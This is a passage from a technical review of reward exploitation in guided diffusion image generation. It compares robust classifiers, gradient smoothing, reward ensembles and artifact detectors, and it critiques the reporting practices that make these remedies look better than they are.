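The clean-trained classifier made the images worse, while the other two classifiers improved them. Ganz and Elad started from the same set of images each time, so random variation between samples affects the results less than in most FID comparisons.

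Another experiment refined images from a much weaker generator, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, and varied the size of the attacks used to train the classifier. Refinement lowered FID from 22.32 to 19.71 with a classifier trained without attacks, to 16.28 with attacks of up to 0.5, and to 15.87 with attacks of up to 1. So even an ordinary classifier can help when the images are poor, presumably because it corrects larger errors than it adds.

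People preferred the refined version in 56% of 1,038 answers about 100 ImageNet images, and the original in 19%. But they were asked which image looked better, and Ganz and Elad describe the refined images as sharper and higher in contrast. High contrast is also a common sign of reward exploitation, so a question about realism would have been more informative.

FID is not fully independent of the guidance in these tests, because it is computed with Inception, which is also an ImageNet classifier. Kawar and colleagues mention the concern that following a classifier's gradient resembles an attack on Inception, which could improve FID without improving the images. Following a classifier's gradient doesn't automatically improve FID, however, since the score worsened to 3.19 with the clean-trained classifier.

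### Why clean-trained classifiers mislead guidance

Shen and colleagues explain why a network trained only on clean images is more likely to give adversarial gradients. If a loss never exceeds $C$, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ produces a function whose slope is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \frac{0.8\,C}{\sigma}$$

A classifier trained on noisy images approximates such an average, so a tiny change to the image can't alter its loss much, whereas training on clean images doesn't impose this limit.

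The limit loosens as the noise shrinks during sampling, from $1.6C$ when $\sigma$ is 0.5 to $80C$ when $\sigma$ is 0.01. Noise training therefore gives little protection near the end of sampling, when fine texture forms. This may be why adversarial training still helps a classifier already trained on noise.

### Steadying the gradient without retraining

If erratic gradients are the problem with classifiers trained on clean images, steadying the gradients during sampling might work as well as retraining. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GradCheck* on synthetic images of four kinds of sports balls. Their "robust" classifier was trained on noisy images but not on adversarial attacks, so it is equivalent to Kawar and colleagues' ordinary classifier.

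With a classifier trained on clean images, the guidance directions at neighboring steps were almost perpendicular, as random directions would be. The researchers tried two fixes. The first was to classify the clean-image estimate instead of the noisy image. The second was ADAM, an optimization method that divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square.

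| Fix | Clean-trained: FID | Clean-trained: accuracy | Noise-trained: FID | Noise-trained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 96.9% |
| Clean-image estimate | 103.3 | 39.1% | 38.1 | 81.3% |
| ADAM | 127.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 92.2% |
| Both | 24.3 | 85.9% | 34.5 | 78.1% |

Together, the two fixes brought the clean-trained classifier close to the noise-trained one. ADAM alone made the directions steadier but did not improve the images, so a steady direction is not enough if it is wrong. The fixes made the noise-trained classifier worse. Vaeth and colleagues attribute this to excessive smoothing, but most of the damage appeared with the clean-image estimate alone, which involves no averaging over time.

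These figures are rough. Each comes from 64 images at one guidance strength, and the guiding classifier also measured the accuracy, which is circular.

The successor study has much larger samples and a sweep of strengths. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, guided face generation toward women and made 50,176 images at each setting. They replaced ADAM with a simple moving average:

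$$v_t = 0.99\,v_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the newest gradient and $v_{t-1}$ is the average from the previous sampling step. Without any fix, the clean-trained classifier pushed samples so far off course that the sampler produced no usable images. With the fixes, accuracy became consistently high once guidance was strong enough.

Measured against all faces, the noise-trained classifier's FID rose steadily with guidance strength, as it should when the target is only women. FID rose faster for a clean-trained classifier with the clean-image estimate and ADAM. Some of that faster rise may just reflect stronger guidance, because ADAM rescales the gradient and so applies more guidance at the same nominal strength. With the moving average, FID rose and then leveled off until the strength passed about 500.

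The noise-trained classifier's FID against photographs of women only improved up to a strength of about 40 and then got worse. The clean-trained classifier with the moving average had the best score of any setup, 13.9 at a strength of 150, where its FID against all faces was 29.4. The researchers tested a range of strengths for each setup, so a badly chosen strength for the noise-trained classifier is unlikely to explain its worse score.

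The method also worked on sports balls. When the target was baseballs, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 91.1%, FID against real baseballs fell from 155.2 to 18.5, and FID against all balls rose from 54.4 to 69.6. On larger face images, with an existing diffusion model, accuracy passed 99% and FID against women fell by 7.5 points, although that test used only 1,024 images. Accuracy was again measured with the guiding classifier.

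It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from steadier gradients. The moving average starts at zero, and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately left out the usual correction for this because early gradients are unreliable. With a constant gradient, the average would reach only about 40% of the gradient's full size after 50 of the 400 sampling steps, and 63% after 100. The method therefore also weakens early guidance, much as reward damping does. Testing plain guidance with the same gradual start but no averaging would separate the two effects.

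Neither study includes an adversarially trained classifier. They show that steadier gradients can make up for a lack of noise training, but Kawar and colleagues' baseline already had noise training. Gradient stability is therefore only a possible explanation for what adversarial training adds.

### What the denoiser contributes

The clean-image estimate helps partly because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, prove that, for a perfect denoiser, this multiplies the classifier's gradient by

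$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[m \mid x]$$

where $x$ is the noisy image and $m$ is a clean image that could have produced it, apart from a scaling factor in some diffusion models. The multiplication stretches the gradient along directions in which the plausible images differ. If their variance is 100 times larger for the color of a wing than for some pattern of static, the wing's part of the gradient grows by 100 times as much. The denoiser therefore acts as a soft version of manifold projection. Plain guidance already includes this filter and still suffers from exploitation, so the filter is clearly not sufficient with real denoisers and strong guidance.

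Sastry and colleagues trained guidance classifiers on both the noisy image and the clean-image estimate. FID was lower than with classifiers given only the noisy image, falling from 2.81 to 2.34 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.44 to 5.24 on ImageNet, while precision and recall barely changed. The new classifiers were also more accurate on noisy images (36.1% on ImageNet, up from 33.8%), so better gradients may not be the only reason for the improvement.

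### What random augmentation recovered

Shen and colleagues' own remedy averages the gradient over altered copies of the image. They used ten random shifts, resizings, color changes and cutouts. They argue that Gaussian noise would require an impractical number of copies for a good average because images have so many pixels. On ImageNet, their method raised the time per sampling step only slightly, from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the guiding network is small compared with the diffusion model.

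In a test without a diffusion model, Shen and colleagues found that augmentation made the target's color and shape emerge from the off-the-shelf classifier. An adversarially trained classifier gave more vivid results than even the noise-trained one. They conclude that training-free methods cannot fully eliminate adversarial gradients.

They then added augmentation to FreeDoM and tested it on 1,000 faces for each kind of guidance. Distance here measures how far the image is from the requested condition, so lower is better on both measures:

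| Guide | FreeDoM: distance | FreeDoM: FID | With changes: distance | With changes: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face layout | 1657.0 | 38.65 | 1575.7 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 52.18 | 30.41 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 46.13 | 10.72 | 41.25 |

The changes improved both measures every time, so they did more than weaken guidance. They also beat manifold projection on both measures in all three tasks. But they included a second remedy, the Polyak step size, which adapts the guidance strength to the size of the gradient at each step. Shen and colleagues do not report results for the two remedies separately, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from augmentation. With text guidance on ImageNet, the combination raised the CLIP score from 25.9 to 27.7. This is a weak check on exploitation because the images were guided by one CLIP model and scored by a larger one.

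Training a guidance model on noisy images can make augmentation unnecessary. *GLIDE* (2021), a text-to-image study, found that guidance from a CLIP model trained this way compared favorably with guidance from the public CLIP model, without the augmentations that the public model needed.

### The cost in accuracy

Kawar and colleagues do not report their robust classifier's accuracy, so the effect of adversarial training on accuracy in their experiments is unknown. A loss of accuracy could also have had little effect on their results, because the diffusion model already received the requested class as an input. A less accurate classifier would probably do more harm if it alone had to tell similar species apart. The BIGRoC results give some idea of the risk: refinement lowered FID from 2.97 to 2.53 when the robust classifier received each image's true class, but only to 2.77 when it had to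 guess the class.

Milder kinds of robustness reduce accuracy on clean images very little. In the sports-ball study, the clean-trained and noise-trained classifiers both identified about 99% of clean images. When Sastry and colleagues added denoised images to the training of a standard ImageNet classifier, its accuracy on clean images fell from 76.15% to 75.95%.

Adversarial training also takes more computation, with up to seven extra gradient steps per image in Kawar and colleagues' version. It also requires a separate robust model for every new reward, whereas augmentation and methods for steadying gradients work with existing models.

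### Few tests with preference rewards

Few studies have tested robust human-preference rewards, and no published study appears to have guided a diffusion model with an adversarially trained PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) consider such a reward impractical to build because it would need a more expressive model and a lot of labeled data.

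The nearest existing model is a robust version of CLIP. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) made adversarial changes to images so that CLIP no longer matched them to their captions, then trained its image encoder to match them anyway. They limited these changes to the equivalent of about one brightness level out of 255 per pixel, to avoid destroying CLIP's general knowledge. The robust model's gradients resembled the text prompt more than those of ordinary CLIP or of CLIP averaged over Gaussian noise. Without augmentation, the robust model also produced recognizable drawings in a program that draws with curves, where ordinary CLIP failed.

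Ganz and Elad did not test the robust model in diffusion guidance, and matching a caption is different from predicting preference. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports that images made directly from the model's gradients are often unrealistic and depend heavily on augmentation.

Kim and Sim's own remedy works with real preference rewards, but in fine-tuning. It replaces the reward of an image with the lowest reward nearby, which they approximate by taking one short step down the gradient:

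$$\tilde r(x) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

An image on a narrow spike of reward scores poorly under this rule, while an image on a broad plateau keeps its score. Their full method also makes a similar worst-case change to the diffusion model's weights. HPSv2 was the training reward in these results on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
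|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with flattening | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Flattening raised the training reward and both held-out rewards, so it did not work by weakening optimization. The gains were largest with AlignProp, which on its own had barely improved on the untrained model, and much smaller with ReFL, the stronger baseline. Kim and Sim tuned the size of their perturbations but kept each baseline's original settings, so part of the AlignProp gain may reflect a poorly tuned baseline. Their human study had only 17 raters, which they acknowledge is too few for firm conclusions, and they did not measure realism with a distribution metric.

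During one training run, held-out scores were lower when the reward dropped more sharply near the generated images, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. But many things change together over a training run, so this doesn't show that sharpness caused the lower scores.

The same flattened reward could work in guidance, but it would require an extra gradient per step. It would also still miss some kinds of exploitation. For example, if a preference model has learned to score oversaturated color highly, it will probably still do so after any small change to the image. Flattening would not correct this error because it removes only narrow spikes in the reward, and the error is a broad slope.

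## Measured results for reward ensembles and artifact penalties

An ensemble may counter a broad error in one reward model by adding others that do not share it, while an artifact penalty adds a term for a specific fault that the existing rewards do not capture. Most of the evidence on both comes from noise optimization, fine-tuning and language models rather than from guidance.

### Three rules for combining scores

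Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ reward models. They are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $c$ of the variance:

$$\bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \frac{c}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The scores need a common scale, such as standard deviations above the base model's average. Suppose that three reward models give one image 4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another image 1, 1 and 1:

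| Rule | Image scoring 4, 0.2, 0.1 | Image scoring 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −0.21 | 1 |

The uneven scores are typical of an image that exploits one reward model, and the mean favors that image. The minimum favors the other image, as does the variance rule when $c$ is above about 0.13. Most image studies use a weighted sum, which, like the mean, can favor an image that exploits one model.

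In guidance, the rule also sets the weight of each model's gradient. The mean keeps pushing up the score that is already 4. The minimum uses only the gradient of the lowest-scoring model, which may change from step to step. The variance rule multiplies each gradient by $(1 - 2c(r_i - \bar r))/k$. For the uneven image with $c = 0.5$, the weights are −0.52, 0.74 and 0.78, so guidance would lower the highest score. That helps if the 4 is an error but does harm if the image is excellent in a way that only one model measures.

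### Errors that every model shares

None of the three rules helps when all the models overrate the same flaw. Each model's score is $r_i = Q + S + E_i$, where $Q$ is true quality, $S$ is the error that all the models share, and $E_i$ is the model's own error. The mean, the minimum and the variance rule all contain $S$ in full. The variance can't remove it because variance depends only on the differences between scores, and $S$ cancels out of those. An image with a true quality of −0.5, a shared error of 2 and no other error would score 1.5 on every model and beat the image scoring 1, 1 and 1 under all three rules.

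Coste and colleagues tested the rules on language models. They trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment and supplied the training labels. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of these labels to imitate human disagreement. They then used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With flipped labels, picking by the mean eventually led to answers that the larger model rated worse, while picking by the minimum or the variance rule did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules needed a small KL penalty to stop exploitation completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

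The larger model both supplied the labels and served as the judge, so the test could not detect an error that the model had passed on to all five copies. Shared errors also limited the ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023). Those ensembles worked better when the members had separate pretraining than when only the fine-tuning differed, but some exploitation remained because all the members made similar mistakes. By analogy, HPSv2 and PickScore, which share a CLIP model, should make a weaker pair than either would with ImageReward.

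Disagreement between reward models can also be used to choose which images receive another remedy, the KL penalty. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a diffusion model on one reward and uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward only as checks. If an image beats 95% of its batch on the training reward but only 40% and 30% on the checks, its disagreement is 0.95 minus the checks' average of 0.35, or 0.60. The paper applies the KL penalty only to the images with the most disagreement, and reports that penalizing about 10% of images is enough to prevent exploitation. But images on which all three models make the same error would show little disagreement and escape the penalty.

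### ReNO's sum of four rewards

The most complete ensemble ablation close to guidance is in *ReNO*, which adjusts the starting noise of a one-step image generator through 50 gradient steps. It tested every combination of four rewards on the model SD-Turbo. In this table, the attribute score is the average of the benchmark's scores for color, shape and texture:

| Guiding rewards | Attribute score | Aesthetic score |
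|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | 5.647 |
| CLIP score | 0.625 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.588 | 5.711 |
| HPSv2 | 0.625 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.705 | 5.611 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 0.715 | 5.692 |
| All except ImageReward | 0.650 | 5.733 |
| All except CLIP score | 0.718 | 5.713 |
| All four | 0.718 | 5.704 |

ImageReward alone provides about 94% of the four-reward sum's gain in attributes. Adding HPSv2 turns a small aesthetic loss into a gain, and the other two rewards add almost nothing. The sum is also weighted unevenly, with ImageReward having about 62% of the total weight when every reward is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

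This difference between the rewards may look larger than it is because theّ graders share base models with them. ImageReward and the question-answering model that produces the attribute score are both based on BLIP, while the other three rewards and the aesthetic score rely on CLIP.

A leave-one-out test on another set of prompts gives more independent evidence. When the three CLIP-based rewards guided SD-Turbo, the held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.552 to 1.243 and improved for 90.3% of images, so the gain extended beyond the CLIP-based family. But there is no matching test for single rewards, and ReNO also limits the number of steps, clips large gradients and penalizes noise vectors of unusual length, any of which could have helped.

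One comparison suggests that the ensemble does more than weaken optimization. On 50 prompts about color, optimizing the CLIP score alone raised that score from 0.362 to 0.483, while optimizing the sum of four rewards raised it only to 0.437. Yet the sum improved color accuracy by 21.7 points, compared with 9.7 for the CLIP score alone. If weaker optimization explained this difference, stopping the CLIP-only run at 0.437 would more than double its gain in color accuracy, which seems unlikely.

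None of these tests measures realism. ReNO's loss to MIRA in human ratings doesn't answer the question of realism either, because that study used HPSv2 as the guiding reward.

### Ensembles in search and guidance

Methods that select among candidates can also average ranks instead of scores. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched for better starting noise and found that selecting with a single classifier made images less varied as the search grew. For text prompts, they also tried averaging each image's rank under three scorers, so that an extremely high score counts only as first place. Ranks have no useful gradient, so this rule suits selection but not guidance.

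*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) combined eight scorers in a search with an autoregressive model, which builds an image piece by piece. Each scorer did best on its own measure, but the ensemble usually came second and had the best average rank. This result is partly circular because the measures include the scores the ensemble was optimizing.

Guidance studies such as the one on UniCoDe have used weighted sums, but no published study appears to have compared the mean, minimum and variance rules in guidance.

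### What joint training gives up

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* fine-tuned models on one or several rewards. With GenEval as the only reward, the model drew the requested objects but simplified or omitted the background. Adding HPSv2 made the scenes richer again, but the only evidence is a set of example images. The study reports that joint training delays exploitation without eliminating it, and recommends stopping training early.

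A separate experiment shows how much reward joint training can cost. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three equally weighted rewards for 300 iterations, the same number as in the single-reward runs:

| Reward | Untrained | Trained on this reward alone | Trained on all three | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 | 93% |
| HPSv2 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 | 73% |
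| CLIP score | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 | 66% |

The KL penalty in the same study mainly delayed exploitation. Joint training also slows progress on each reward, so it could be mainly delaying exploitation too. But the GenEval score fell little in this experiment, which makes slower training a less likely explanation for the richer backgrounds. Comparing images from both kinds of run at the same GenEval score would test this directly.

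### When one good reward beats a weighted sum

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four rewards of very different quality. On pairs of images that people had compared, the CLIP score predicted the human choice 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT (which measures how well an image reflects its text) 87.6%, and HP (which predicts human preference) 88.5%.

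They argue that exploitation arises because each prompt has its own highest realistic reward, while ordinary training pushes all prompts toward one global target. But in the loss they analyze, the target is a constant from which the reward is subtracted, so it has no effect on the gradient. The problem is therefore that ordinary training has no stopping point.

For each prompt, PG-OT generates 50 images and keeps the reward scores of those that no other image beats on all the rewards at once. Training then moves the model's scores toward this set. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks for signs of exploitation and can remove the reward that seems responsible. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP.

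The main measure is joint domination, the share of images that beat the untrained model's images on every reward counted:

| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| HPS alone | 20.77% | 8.03% | 3.06% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 26.59% | 12.68% | 3.19% |
| Weighted sum, best on all four | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
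| PG-OT | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

Training on HP alone beat all four weighted sums on joint domination, although the sums left fewer images worse on every reward. The sums do not seem to have balanced their component rewards well. Their images beat the untrained model's on HPS 80% to 86% of the time, almost as often as images from training on HPS alone, but on HP only 52% to 57% of the time. Scale may be part of the reason, since HP scores typically vary by about 0.001 among images for one prompt and ICT scores by about 0.1, so HP would have little effect on a sum of raw scores.

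PG-OT's advantage is clearest on the two rewards it kept training on, which makes that comparison circular. On PickScore, which no method trained on, PG-OT averaged 22.82, HP alone 22.77 and the untrained model 22.74. All the weighted sums scored slightly below the untrained model, at 22.68 to 22.70.

People preferred images from PG-OT over those from the best weighted sum in 79.57% of comparisons, over those from the untrained model in 76.34%, and over those from HP alone in 61.29%. All seven win rates in the study are whole multiples of 1/93, which suggests that each is based on 93 comparisons, although the study used 300 prompts. If so, the margin of error on the result against HP alone is about 10 points, which makes it barely distinguishable from an even split. The results favor choosing good rewards and dropping bad ones over adding more rewards to a sum.

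### Artifacts that existing rewards miss

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, with different rewards. Their reinforcement learning uses reward scores but not reward gradients, so the results apply to guidance only by analogy.

Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images. Training on GDino, a reward that uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, produced simple scenes centered on those objects. Combining the two gave steadier improvements but left the colors oversaturated. Duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and merged objects appeared under every reward, including a third based on a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt.

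To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and people had judged one image free of artifacts and the other flawed. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a reward model scored the clean image higher, with ties counting as half:

| Reward model | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
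| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing would usually be right in 43% to 57% of pairs, so HPS is no better than chance, and the aesthetic score seems to favor flawed images slightly. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59, so adding it to HPS rarely creates an incentive to avoid artifacts.

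ArtifactReward, the study's own detector, prompts a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure rewrote the question several times based on the model's mistakes on about 200 labeled images, and kept the versions that worked best. The 80% accuracy would be an overestimate if the test pairs overlapped with those images.

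The researchers then added the detector to the training reward and had GPT-4o grade the results on WISE, a benchmark that tests world knowledge. These are the scores for the version of Janus-Pro with 1 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 |
| HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.3185 | 0.4805 | 0.5960 |
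| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
| All three | 0.3335 | 0.5765 | 0.5210 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism by 0.1245 and lowered aesthetics by 0.0645, so realism rose about 1.9 times as much as aesthetics fell. The ratio was almost the same for GDino, but GDino raised realism less than a quarter as much as ArtifactReward did.

Less training on HPS would also have lowered aesthetics, so the trade-off alone does not show that the detector was needed. The 7-billion-parameter version offers a better check. HPS training lowered its realism from 0.5470 to 0.4745 and raised its aesthetics from 0.5528 to 0.6530. Stopping sooner would probably have given a realism score between those two values. With ArtifactReward added, realism was 0.6605 and aesthetics 0.5815, both above the untrained model's scores, so weaker HPS training is unlikely to explain the gain in realism.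 An ordinary ensemble also did much better on this larger model, where adding GDino to HPS raised realism to 0.5697 and aesthetics to 0.6755.

The detector and the grader are both vision-language models asked about realism, so they may share some errors. Two other benchmarks, which also use AI judges, gave mixed results. On the smaller model, a score for faithfulness to reality and the prompt was 0.757 with HPS alone, 0.784 with HPS and GDino, and 0.930 with HPS and ArtifactReward. A second score, which combines clarity, authenticity and aesthetics, was 0.424 with HPS alone, 0.448 with HPS and GDino, and 0.446 with HPS and ArtifactReward. On the larger model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and GDino lowered the second score from 0.462 to 0.456.

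If such a detector were used in guidance, it could mistake the blur of early clean-image estimates for an artifact. Guidance would also follow the detector's gradient, which could lead to images that the detector scores as artifact-free but in which people still see artifacts.

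## Reporting choices that make a remedy look better than it is

Few of the studies described so far report enough to compute the gain at matched reward. The omissions tend to favor the remedy, even when unintended, because researchers usually know their own method's settings much better than the baseline's.

### One guidance strength

If a study runs plain guidance and a remedy at the same nominal strength, a remedy that weakens guidance will usually produce samples that look more realistic. Comparing the two at the same reward corrects this.

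A comparison of base models shows how large the effect can be. Lee and Lee guided images of ImageNet classes toward the style of a painting. They measured the distance from the target style and how often a classifier still recognized the original subject. These are three of their results for SiT and JiT-H, two of the models from the bird benchmark:

| Model | Guidance strength | Style distance (lower is better) | Subject recognized |
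|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 4 | 5.316 | 71.25% |
| JiT-H | 4 | 5.598 | 87.00% |
| JiT-H | 25 | 5.345 | 63.50% |

Lee and Lee compare the models at a strength of 4 and point out that JiT-H preserves the subject more often. But at that strength, guidance reduces JiT-H's style distance only about half as much as SiT's. At a strength of 25, JiT-H comes close to SiT's style distance, but SiT is better on both measures. JiT-H is ahead again only under the strongest guidance.

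Loose matching can also mislead. In another comparison, Lee and Lee match models at a recognition rate of about 80% and report that JiT-H leads DiT by 0.13 in style distance. JiT-H's rate was 80.0%, but the DiT setting they chose had a rate of 85.75%. DiT's next setting, at 78.5%, was closer to 80% and would have cut the lead to 0.03. Interpolating DiT's results to exactly 80% gives a lead of 0.05.

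### A baseline that has already collapsed

Under very strong guidance, almost any change helps. In PixelFlow's results on the bird benchmark, for example, a "remedy" that only cut the strength from 5 to 2 would have improved both Child FID and accuracy. If the collapsed setting were the only baseline, this would look like a gain in both realism and control.

A comparison is fairer if it reports the baseline at its best strength as well as at the strength where it fails. For noise optimization, the number of rounds and the number of sampling steps also act as strengths. Zhai and colleagues found that DNO's aesthetic score keeps rising as the sampler takes more steps, while that of their own method, MIRA, stays almost flat. They treat DNO's rise as a sign of reward exploitation. If they are right, the choice of 100 steps partly determines how badly DNO does.

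They also found that a heavier MIRA penalty lowers the reward and raises the CLIP score, and they note that stopping early does the same. Plotting reward against CLIP score for both methods on one graph would show whether the penalty does anything that stopping early does not.

### A tuned remedy against a default baseline

Zhai and colleagues set MIRA's penalty weight separately for each reward: 0.2 for the aesthetic score, 0.5 for HPSv2 and PickScore, 0.8 for darkness and 1 for brightness. They say they chose these weights to balance reward against win rate, which is also their main result. Most baselines kept their default settings.

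Choosing a setting by its final score inflates that score, even if the settings are equally good. On 45 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7.5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring of five equally good settings would appear, on average, nearly 9 points better than it is. Using the same prompts for every setting reduces this inflation by making the errors similar. Averaging over several seeds also reduces it.

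Liao and colleagues took more care with their baselines, using published settings where available and otherwise reporting the best settings they found. But published settings may not suit a new task or number of steps. The plain-guidance baseline, for example, kept the same strength for 100 steps as for 1,000.

A fairer procedure gives every method the same number of tuning runs and keeps the tuning prompts out of the final results. The paper should also report how many settings the researchers tried for each method.

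### Extra computation

A remedy may do better simply because it runs the network more often. Lee and Lee give examples from earlier guidance papers. One method averages over 20 random samples, another repeats its steps up to 16 times, and DAS develops several candidate images at once. Without a baseline that uses the same amount of computation, readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the idea rather than the extra computation.

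MIRA's comparison with best-of-50 is a rare case where both kinds of result exist. In the main experiment, MIRA had about three times as long per image, and in a later one, both had the same time. These are MIRA's win rates on the animal prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Reward | MIRA given about 3 times as long | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 62.00% | 53.33% |
| Brightness | 86.66% | 82.22% |
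| Darkness | 90.33% | 80.00% |

MIRA's win rate fell under all three rewards when running times were equal. With only 45 prompts, each fall could be due to chance, but one would expect falls if extra time had helped MIRA. In the time MIRA took in the main experiment, best-of-N could have generated about 150 images instead of 50.

The unit used to count computation can also make a method look better than it is. Ye and colleagues gave each search method 200 reward evaluations and counted each one as a complete image. That is accurate for methods that search over the starting noise, including their own, Spectral Evolution Search (SES). But methods that branch partway through sampling can finish a candidate from the current step, which takes fewer network runs. If the branches are spread evenly over the 50 steps, finishing a candidate takes about 25 runs on average, so equal numbers of evaluations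 could give SES nearly twice as much computation as a branching method. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their count may not translate directly into running time.

Running time on the same hardware is the easiest measure to compare, but memory also limits which methods people can use. MIRA needed about 9 GB, while three of its four competitors in the equal-time test needed more than 20 GB.

### Small image sets and convenient references

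Random error alone favors neither method, but it makes the remedy look better when researchers run several small experiments and emphasize the ones that went well.

FID's small-sample bias also makes remedies that reduce variety look better than they are. Liao and colleagues computed FID from only 100 images at a time. The covariance matrix of 100 images can describe variation in at most 99 directions, while Inception features have 2,048 dimensions. Liao and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 150 test images to check whether differences were statistically significant. Resampling shows how much a score depends on the particular images, but it does not remove the bias.

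The choice of reference set can favor a remedy even when the samples are large. Any remedy that weakens guidance will score better on distance from the unguided model, which Zhai and colleagues used for MIRA. A simple safeguard is to list the unguided model as a competing method. If it gets the best score, the metric alone can't show that a remedy is useful.

### Selected images and selected metrics

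Example images persuade readers quickly, and they are easy to select. Suppose a remedy has no effect on average, and a researcher makes 20 pairs of images and publishes the pair that most favors the remedy. In that pair, the remedy will lead by an average of 1.87 standard deviations of the difference between paired images.

Random selection avoids this. Lee and Lee show 15 randomly drawn images for each of five species, although they chose those species for being visually distinct. Showing the images from the first few seeds for a fixed list of prompts would leave less room for choice.

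Selecting which metrics to report has a similar effect. If two methods are equally good, the chance that a particular one leads on at least one of five independent metrics is 97%. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers the figure, but most methods will still look good on some metric in a long list.

A paper's summary of its results can be selective even when its tables are complete. Liao and colleagues write that their method, DiffRGD, outperformed the baselines on Gaussian deblurring. DiffRGD had the best LPIPS and FID, but DSG had a higher PSNR (27.45 versus 26.80), and another baseline tied with it on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

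Averaging across rewards can also make a remedy look better than it is. Zhai and colleagues report 63 win rates for MIRA in their main table, and 42 of them are for the toy rewards, brightness and darkness. MIRA's average win rate is about 80% on those two rewards and 63% on the aesthetic score. Pooling all 63 win rates gives 74%, which mostly reflects how many toy experiments the table contains.

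The correction is to name one main measure and one main reward before running the final experiments, and to report the rest as secondary.

### A survey of 17 guidance papers

In their July 2026 study, Lee and Lee examined the methods of 17 papers on training-free guidance from 2022 to 2025. Four of the papers propose methods that alter the model's attention layers, the parts that relate different regions of an image to each other. These methods use no external reward, so they have no reward to exploit. Separating them out changes the picture considerably:

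| Practice | All 17 papers | The 4 attention papers | The other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used 50,000 images for FID | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reported precision and recall | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Swept guidance strength | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fully matched computation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| High or very high risk of circular evaluation | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Almost all of the good practice comes from papers in which reward exploitation can't occur. Of the 13 papers in which it can, one used between 10,000 and 50,000 images for FID, and four partly matched computation across the methods they compared. Some evaluations were circular. FreeDoM used the same networks to guide and score its images, and Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion used the face-recognition network ArcFace for both.

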